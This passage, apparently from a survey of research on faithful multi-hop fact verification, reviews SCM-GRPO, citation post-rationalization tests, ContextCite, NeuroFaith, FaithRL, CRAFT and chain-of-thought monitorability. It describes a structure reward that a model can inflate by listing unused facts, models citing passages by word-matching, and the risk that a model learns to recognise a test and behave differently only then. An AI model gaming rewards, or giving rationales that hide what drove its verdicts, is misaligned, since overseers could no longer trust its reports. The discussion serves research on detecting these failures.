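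Qwen3-14B could overlook the wrong number because it was prompted to weigh sub-claims by importance and not to trust their labels blindly. This flexibility suits breaking news, but it means the sub-claim labels don't determine the verdict.

Each of the four Germanwings sub-claims can be checked independently. If the rest of the dataset is similar, the study provides less evidence about multi-hop claims, where one step often depends on the answer to another.

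Another approach is to train a model to write sub-claims that suit the verifier checking them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that this improved accuracy, but its evaluation didn't include multi-hop benchmarks.

### SCM-GRPO: writing the reasoning as a graph

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, train a model to write its reasoning as a graph. Facts from the evidence are the *root nodes*, which don't depend on anything else in the graph. Intermediate conclusions and the verdict are *derived nodes*, and the model has to list the *parents* of each one, meaning the nodes it follows from. A graph for the Ford Fusion claim might look like this:

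| Node | Content | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | Trevor Bayne drives a Ford Fusion | None |
| U2 | The Ford Fusion came out for the 2006 model year | None |
| U3 | Patrick Carpentier was the 1997 CART Rookie of the Year | None |
| U4 | Carpentier drove a Ford Fusion in the NASCAR series | None |
| V1 | The model Bayne drives came out for 2006 | U1, U2 |
| V2 | The 1997 Rookie of the Year drove the same model | U1, U3, U4 |
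| V3 | The evidence supports the claim | V1, V2 |

The model may add a derived node only if all its parents are already in the graph. For example, V2 can't come before U4, and V3 can't come before V2. The rule prevents circular arguments and shows which facts each conclusion is supposed to rest on.

The method takes its name and notation from *structural causal models*, which researchers use to predict the effect of changing a variable. Bu and colleagues state that they don't do this kind of causal inference. Their graph describes how the written statements depend on one another, not what caused the model's verdict.

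**Training on generated graphs.** A larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrote 10,539 graphs for claims from the HoVer and EX-FEVER training sets. Bu and colleagues removed 96 graphs with the wrong verdict and three with length problems, then trained Qwen3-8B to write graphs like the rest. They didn't check whether each conclusion followed from its parent nodes, so a graph with faulty steps could stay in the training data if its verdict was right.

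The larger model's verdicts were therefore right 99% of the time, far above any accuracy in the paper's main results. The model may have had access to the correct labels, or the researchers may have filtered the graphs earlier, but the paper mentions neither.

**Training with rewards.** The second stage uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several graphs for the same claim, and training compares the reward for each graph with the group's average:

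advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes graphs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The best settings combined three rewards:

reward = correctness + 0.5 × structure + 0.2 × length

- *Correctness* is 20 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one.
- *Structure* is γ tanh((*U* − *V*)/δ), where *U* is the number of root nodes, *V* is the number of derived nodes, and γ and δ set the scale. It increases as the graph gains facts relative to conclusions.
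- *Length* is zero for an output of 80 to 160 tokens and becomes more negative the further the output is outside that range.

The last two rewards came from an earlier experiment in which accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning up to a point and then fell. The model may write more when claims are harder, so this doesn't prove that long reasoning causes mistakes.

When every graph in a group has the same verdict, the correctness reward cancels out, and the model learns only from differences in structure and length.

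### What the extra evidence nodes do

The structure reward counts facts without checking whether any conclusion uses them. The Ford Fusion graph has four root nodes and three derived nodes, a difference of one. Adding three distractors as root nodes would raise the difference to four and increase the reward, even if no conclusion listed them as parents.

The paper's statistics suggest that something like this happened. After the reward training, 88.7% of the nodes were facts from the evidence, and the number of dependency paths per node fell from 0.60 to 0.29. Bu and colleagues interpret this as more efficient use of evidence. They don't define a path, but it could be a link between two nodes or a route from a fact to the verdict. Either way, each fact used in a conclusion needs at least one path, so the model could have used at most about a third of the facts. It would have listed the rest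 without using them in its reasoning.

### Results and missing comparisons

The table gives accuracy in per cent. The average covers all five test sets.

| Method | HoVer, two hops | HoVer, three hops | HoVer, four hops | EX-FEVER, two hops | EX-FEVER, three hops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, verdict only | 56.29 | 57.60 | 48.28 | 65.85 | 64.01 | 58.41 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted to write a graph | 56.43 | 47.20 | 48.36 | 59.73 | 58.38 | 54.02 |
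| Qwen3-8B with ProgramFC | 64.76 | 62.85 | 59.45 | 68.42 | 66.08 | 64.31 |
| GPT-3.5 with ProgramFC | 66.84 | 55.35 | 52.60 | 71.60 | 62.40 | 61.76 |
| GPT-3.5, verdict only | 72.56 | 61.70 | 59.57 | 81.03 | 73.02 | 69.58 |
| SCM-GRPO | 73.42 | 63.15 | 60.88 | 82.66 | 75.00 | 71.02 |

Prompting Qwen3-8B for a graph without the training lowered its average accuracy from 58.41% to 54.02%, so the format didn't help by itself. ProgramFC raised Qwen3-8B's average by about six points but lowered GPT-3.5's by about eight.

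SCM-GRPO had the highest average, 71.02%, but most of the improvement probably came from the first stage of training, on the generated graphs. In a separate comparison, the model scored 69.16% after that stage and 70.35% after the reward training.

The structure reward seems to have contributed little. In another test, removing it lowered accuracy from 75.44% to 74.27%. This is a difference of two claims if the test used 171 claims, which is consistent with all its accuracies. Removing the length reward lowered accuracy to 64.33%.

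The paper also lacks an important control, a Qwen3-8B trained on the same claims to give only the verdict, so the gain could come from training on HoVer and EX-FEVER rather than from writing graphs.

### Does the written graph produce the verdict?

The main results measure accuracy, which doesn't show whether the model used its graph. Bu and colleagues separately report that every derived node comes after its listed parents in over 95% of graphs, a share they call the "structural faithfulness rate." Since the rate is below 100%, it appears that the model learned to follow this order and that the software doesn't enforce it.

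This measure covers the form of the graph, not its content. If V2 in the Ford Fusion graph listed only U2 as its parent, the graph would still count as faithful, even though a car's release year is not evidence of who drove it.

*Graph of Verification* (2025) describes a stricter check, in which a language model judges each step using premises that have already passed. That could catch the faulty V2 if the judging model recognised the mistake. But the verifier may have written down a sound argument without relying on it to reach its verdict.

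ProgramFC avoids part of this problem because its interpreter calculates the verdict from the results of the steps. SCM-GRPO has no interpreter. Its model writes "supported" or "refuted" after the graph, with the claim and all the evidence still available, so it could write V1 and V2 as true and then refute the claim. It could also settle on a verdict before writing the graph, then write a graph to match.

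## Do language models rely on the evidence and reasons they give?

In SCM-GRPO, the verdict does not have to follow from the written graph, and most language models that verify claims can also give verdicts that don't follow from their written reasoning. These models usually give a verdict with citations and a written argument. Readers can check whether a cited passage supports the verdict by reading it, but finding out whether the model used that passage, or whether the written argument led to the verdict, takes experiments on the model.

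### A correct citation added after the verdict

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *post-rationalization* for when a model answers from memory and then finds a passage to cite. Its example is a question about the capital of Germany, which as a claim would be that Berlin is the capital. Suppose one passage names Berlin as the capital, another describes the city's nightlife, and three verifiers all answer "supported" and correctly cite the passage about the capital. The table gives invented values for each verifier's confidence in "supported".

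| How the verifier decides | Both passages | Capital passage removed | Capital passage names Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the passage | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Answers from memory, then finds a passage to cite | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Reads the passage, but uses memory if it is missing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Removing the passage makes the verifier with a fallback appear not to use the evidence. Altering the passage gives the right result for all three verifiers, but this test can also mislead. A verifier that normally uses its evidence might reject the altered passage because it learned in training that the capital is Berlin. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem in REALHOP by using invented names, which a model has learned nothing about in training.

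Answering from memory is a real possibility in fact verification, since GPT-3.5 did nearly as well in AFEV without the retrieved evidence.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the passage was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. If a verifier misread the nightlife passage and cited it, the citation would count as unfaithful under this definition, even though it would show a developer where the mistake came from. It is therefore more useful to judge separately whether a passage supports a statement and whether the model used it.

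Some systems write an answer first and then search for passages to cite. Those citations can't show what the model used, because the model finished its answer before the search began.

### Do citations follow the wording?

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by planting words in other passages. Their model was Command R+, which Cohere trained to answer questions with citations. The test has three steps:

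1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and cites them.
2. The experimenter copies a short cited phrase from the answer to the end of a different passage.
3. The model answers again, and the experimenter checks whether it now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

A phrase such as "Emperor penguin" supports nothing without context, so a model that cites passages for their meaning should ignore it. When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, Command R+ cited the altered passage 12% of the time if the passage was random, 57% if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

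Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control that had no planted words. The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for something else. Qwen2.5-7B cited 79% to 90% of these passages somewhere in its answer after planting, but the planted words can't explain the high rate because the model had cited all of these passages before planting. Counting only citations attached to the copied phrase gave an effect of 11 to 20 points.

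In their main test, the researchers added four words to a retrieved passage the model hadn't cited and left the original source in place. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

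The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards based on correct answers.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Search-R1 (%) | ReSearch (%) | R-Search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
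| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

On the first three datasets, which use Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-7B moved 145 of 1,123 citations, or about one in eight. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers. Training for correct answers didn't help, and the only statistically significant change was R-Search's rise on RAGTruth. The study could have missed improvements smaller than about seven points, and it gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search.

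These rates don't measure the total share of unfaithful citations. A model that answered from memory and then chose the best supporting passage would pass every time. The test can also fail a model that did nothing wrong. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage does contain the words, so a model told to answer from the passages might reasonably cite it.

Both studies used question answering. Citing evidence by matching words could be a bigger problem in fact verification, because distractors there resemble the claim even when no one has planted them.

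### Tracing a verdict to its evidence

Another approach is to ignore the model's citations and measure which evidence affected its output. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish *corroborative* attribution, which finds passages that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds passages that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a passage, only contributive attribution will identify that passage.

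For a verdict, their method would work like this:

1. Choose a random half or so of the evidence sentences, remove the rest, and record the probability *p* that the model gives its original verdict.
2. Repeat this for many random selections.
3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the results from which sentences were present:

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *wᵢvᵢ*

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it is missing, and the weight *wᵢ* is the sentence's score. The fitting penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. This saves computation when only a few sentences matter. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random selections were enough.

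Random removal handles redundant evidence better than removing one piece at a time. In the town-hall example, pieces A and B together establish where the architect was born, and C and D may offer a second route to the same fact. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.93 when it has a complete route and 0.50 otherwise. On the formula's scale, these values are 2.59 and 0. Without the penalty, the scores would be as follows.

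| Method | Only A and B form a route | C and D form a second route |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one piece at a time | A and B: 2.59; C and D: 0 | All four: 0 |
| Remove random sets | A and B: 1.29; C and D: 0 | All four: 0.97 |

When there are two routes, random removal is the only method that gives the pieces of evidence any credit. But the four equal scores don't show that A works only with B and C only with D, because the formula adds up each piece's separate contribution.

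Longer chains are even harder. If the verdict depended on having all five pieces of the Sardouk rationale together, a random half of the evidence would have a 1 in 32 chance of containing them all. With 32 selections, there would be a 36% chance that none contained all five, leaving the fit with no examples of the full set to learn from.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-ranked sentences and by predicting the effect of new random removals. On three datasets, including HotpotQA, ContextCite with 32 selections matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time. Attention weights came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. Many HotpotQA questions need only one paragraph, so ContextCite's good results there don't show that it handles multi-hop reasoning.

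The study also gave Llama-3-8B only the sentences that had most influenced an answer and asked it whether the answer was correct. The model's judgements were considerably more accurate than when it had the full text. A fact-checker could similarly find the text that influenced a verdict and then read it to see whether it supports the verdict.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reduces the computation needed for each new input. It trains one model on many examples to use attention weights to predict the effects of removing parts of the input, rather than fitting a new formula each time.

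Removal tests have two limits here. First, Hase and colleagues object that incomplete inputs are unlike those a model trained on. Second, when a model writes an argument before its verdict, ContextCite keeps that argument fixed while scoring the verdict. The argument may already repeat facts from the evidence, so removing the evidence could have little effect on the verdict even if the model had used the evidence to write the argument. Experimenters would also need to trace the argument's statements to the evidence.

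### Does the written argument lead to the verdict?

Experimenters can test whether a model relies on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning and letting the model continue. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the final answers changed. The models relied on their reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

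For the Ford Fusion claim, an experimenter could edit one step of the model's written reasoning, changing it from the 1997 Rookie of the Year driving the same car as Bayne to his driving a different one. If the verdict stayed "supported", the model probably hadn't relied on that step, though it might have noticed the error and corrected it from the evidence. If the verdict changed to "refuted", the step had some influence, but factors the model didn't write down could also have influenced the verdict.

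Tutek and colleagues (2025) edit the model so that it unlearns the knowledge in a reasoning step, then check whether its answer changes. Other researchers alter the input so that the answer changes, then check whether the model's new explanation mentions the alteration. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, object that the new answer may depend on a part of the input other than the alteration. They also argue that such tests don't examine how the model computes its answer.

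### NeuroFaith: comparing an explanation with internal representations

Bhan and colleagues tested whether the intermediate answer in an explanation also appears inside the model. One of their examples asks for the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. To answer "Sweden" in two hops, a model has to identify Ingmar Bergman first, and they call this intermediate answer the *bridge object*.

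The experiment has four steps:

1. The model answers the question, and the researchers then ask it for a simple explanation.
2. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the bridge object from the explanation. In a separate check, it did this correctly 99.5% of the time.
3. A method called Patchscopes reads the model's internal representations from when it processed the question. It takes the representation at the last token of "Persona" from seven early-to-middle layers, inserts each into a new prompt that asks what it is, and records the model's reply.
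4. The explanation counts as faithful if its bridge object appears in at least one reply.

Suppose the explanation names Bergman. It is faithful if one of the replies is "Ingmar Bergman" and unfaithful if none is, even though Bergman is the right director.

The researchers analysed about 1,500 correct and 1,500 incorrect answers to two-hop questions from the Wikidata-2-hop dataset. In each pair of percentages below, the first is for correct answers and the second for incorrect ones.

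| Measure (%) | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 7.1 | 16.6 | 22.3 | 21.2 |
| Explanation names the right bridge | 58.0 / 56.0 | 74.0 / 55.4 | 77.8 / 55.6 | 70.2 / 37.9 |
| Right bridge found inside the model | 48.3 / 47.4 | 58.5 / 44.3 | 64.9 / 46.9 | 52.9 / 29.6 |
| Explanation's bridge found inside the model | 48.4 / 57.6 | 60.8 / 55.0 | 68.8 / 60.2 | 51.1 / 32.6 |

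The last row measures faithfulness. Explanations of correct answers were faithful 48% to 69% of the time. For three of the models, they were more faithful than explanations of incorrect answers, but for Gemma-2-2B they were less faithful. Among the Gemma models, the larger ones gave more faithful explanations.

In every comparison, explanations named the right bridge more often than Patchscopes found it. For Gemma-2-27B's correct answers, the rates were 77.8% and 64.9%, so in at least 12.9% of these cases the explanation named the right bridge but Patchscopes found no sign of this intermediate step. Bhan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes answer through a direct association or another route, in which case the explanation would be correct but added after the fact.

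Some faithful explanations were wrong. When Gemma-2-27B answered incorrectly, the bridge named in its explanation appeared inside the model 60.2% of the time, and the correct bridge appeared 46.9% of the time. So in at least 13.3% of these cases, the explanation must have named a wrong bridge that the model had also represented internally. These explanations would help a developer find the model's mistake, but they would lose marks if graded against the correct reasoning.

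The experiment is limited evidence of what a model used. Patchscopes can miss information, or the model may store it at another position or layer. Finding "Bergman" inside the model also doesn't prove that the answer depended on it. The questions came without evidence passages, so the experiment tests how models use their memory, not the evidence they are given.

A second NeuroFaith experiment tested more directly whether models use the concepts in their explanations. The models classified news articles and legal clauses, and the researchers subtracted a concept mentioned in the explanation from the model's internal representations. The concept counted toward the explanation's score if subtracting it lowered the model's confidence in its answer. For correct answers, scores ranged from 53% to 96%, and the largest model didn't score highest. Nobody seems to have applied these methods to multi-hop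 claims with supplied evidence, although in principle an experimenter could erase "Ford Fusion" from a verifier's representations and see whether the verdict changed.

Bhan and colleagues also tried to make explanations more faithful by adjusting the models' internal representations. The adjustments turned about 9% to 11% of the Gemma models' unfaithful explanations into faithful ones, as measured by the same Patchscopes test.

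### Training models to show better reasoning

Training a model only for correct answers rewards it even when its reasoning is wrong. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) rewards both the answer and the individual reasoning steps, using the same kind of reinforcement learning as SCM-GRPO.

The reward for the answer depends on how the model performed before training. If it answered a share *x*₀ of questions correctly and a share *y*₀ incorrectly, the rewards are:

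- +*y*₀ for a correct answer, or for answering "I don't know" when the evidence is insufficient
- 0 for "I don't know" when the evidence is sufficient
- −*x*₀ for a wrong answer

On the MuSiQue test set, Qwen2.5-7B initially answered 59.2% of questions correctly and 16.3% incorrectly. At those rates, the reward for a correct answer would be 0.163 and the penalty for a wrong one would be 0.592. When the evidence is sufficient, guessing has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds 0.592/(0.592 + 0.163), or 78%. This discourages guessing without making "I don't know" the best response to every question.

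A separate model then checks each written step against the annotated evidence. In outputs with above-average rewards, training reinforces only the steps that the evidence supports. In the other outputs, it penalises only the unsupported steps, so a sound step isn't penalised for a later mistake. This is the strictest setting, which worked best.

The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-7B on versions of three multi-hop datasets that include questions with missing evidence.

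| Training | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| Rewards for correct answers | 82.8 | 14.4 |
| FaithRL's answer rewards only | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| Step checks added to ordinary answer rewards | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| Complete FaithRL | 82.4 | 7.3 |

Checking the steps lowered accuracy by five points when combined with ordinary rewards, but hardly at all in the complete method, FaithRL. With Llama-3.1-8B, FaithRL was 3.6 points more accurate than training on correct answers alone. The share of Qwen2.5-7B's written steps that the evidence supported rose from 51.4% to 82.5% during training, while ordinary answer rewards produced no meaningful rise.

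Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, address the cost directly. Their method, CRAFT, has a model write a plan, a list of documents to use, its reasoning and an answer. Training rewards the right format, the right documents and the right answer. A fourth reward comes from a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which acts as a judge and checks four things:

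- whether the reasoning follows the plan
- whether it cites only the listed documents
- whether it supports the answer
- whether the cited documents support its statements

The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B. In each pair, the first number is the percentage of answers that exactly match the correct one, and the second is the percentage of outputs the judge rated consistent overall.

| Training | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
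|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8 / 58.5 | 56.5 / 83.3 | 57.9 / 76.9 |
| Answer only, with no written reasoning | 50.0 / – | 59.8 / – | 60.3 / – |
| CRAFT without the judge's reward | 51.5 / 82.0 | 62.5 / 94.8 | 76.5 / 94.7 |
| Complete CRAFT | 53.1 / 83.9 | 64.1 / 96.3 | 78.2 / 96.8 |

The judge's reward raised accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 points and the judge's score by 1.5 to 2.1, but most of the improvement in both came from the other rewards. The smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) became less accurate on all three datasets, apparently because the full format was too difficult for it.

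### Do the judges measure support or use?

Both training methods measure whether the evidence supports the written reasoning, but not whether the model used the evidence to reach its answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, describing their faithfulness score as a property of the written output and not of the model's hidden computation.

One question in FaithRL's data is when the original artist of "Crazy Little Thing Called Love" died. The annotated evidence is two facts, that Freddie Mercury wrote the song and that he died in 1991. A model could recall "1991" from its training, then write both facts as its reasoning. Every step would pass the check, as it would if the model had worked out the answer from the documents.

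CRAFT's judge agreed with human annotators on 93% of checks, but the annotators were answering the same questions about support as the judge. CRAFT also used the same judge for training and testing, so part of the model's gain in score could come from learning what the judge accepts.

Training a verifier to write supported rationales could make them less faithful. Suppose the verifier relies on PolitiHop's sentence about a flagged post, a kind of sentence that tends to accompany false claims. If the verifier writes that it used this sentence, a judge that compares its steps with the human-marked evidence would mark that step as unsupported. Training would then make the verifier less likely to mention the sentence but wouldn't necessarily stop it from using the sentence, so the rationale could look better supported while revealing less about how the verifier reached its verdict.

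Training that rewards a model for using evidence would have to involve changing the evidence. Khan and Bhuyan propose planting words in an uncited passage during training and penalising the model if it then cites that passage instead. This would discourage the model from choosing citations by matching words, but a model that answers from memory and then cites the best passage would not be penalised. Training could also reward a model for changing its verdict when the experimenter alters the cited evidence. However, the model might learn to recognise the test and behave differently only then, a risk illustrated by the wrapper that Hsia and colleagues built.

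### Reasoning that models don't write down

Written reasoning is most informative when a model can't reach its verdict without it. The models in the NeuroFaith experiment answered 7% to 22% of two-hop questions correctly when they had to answer before explaining. If models that weak had written out the steps first, doing so would probably have been part of solving the problem.

More capable models have less need to write out their reasoning steps. Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. As pretraining improves, a verifier may be able to combine several pieces of evidence internally and then write an argument that played little part in its verdict. Evidence that one model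 depended on its written reasoning therefore doesn't show that its successor does.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found that a monitor can generally, though not perfectly, predict properties of frontier models' behaviour from their written reasoning, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. A two-sentence rationale under a verdict gives a reader much less information.

Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, that reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs to write its reasoning from whether that reasoning reveals why it gave its answer. For example, a verifier might need to write down that Bayne drives a Ford Fusion before it can check the rest of the claim. The words "did not" in the claim could still make it more likely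 to answer "refuted" without appearing in its reasoning.

To test whether a verifier needs its written reasoning, an experimenter can have it give its verdict on the same claims without writing any reasoning first. If the verdict on a claim stays the same, the model didn't need the argument to reach it, and readers should treat the argument as a case for the verdict rather than a record of how the model reached it.
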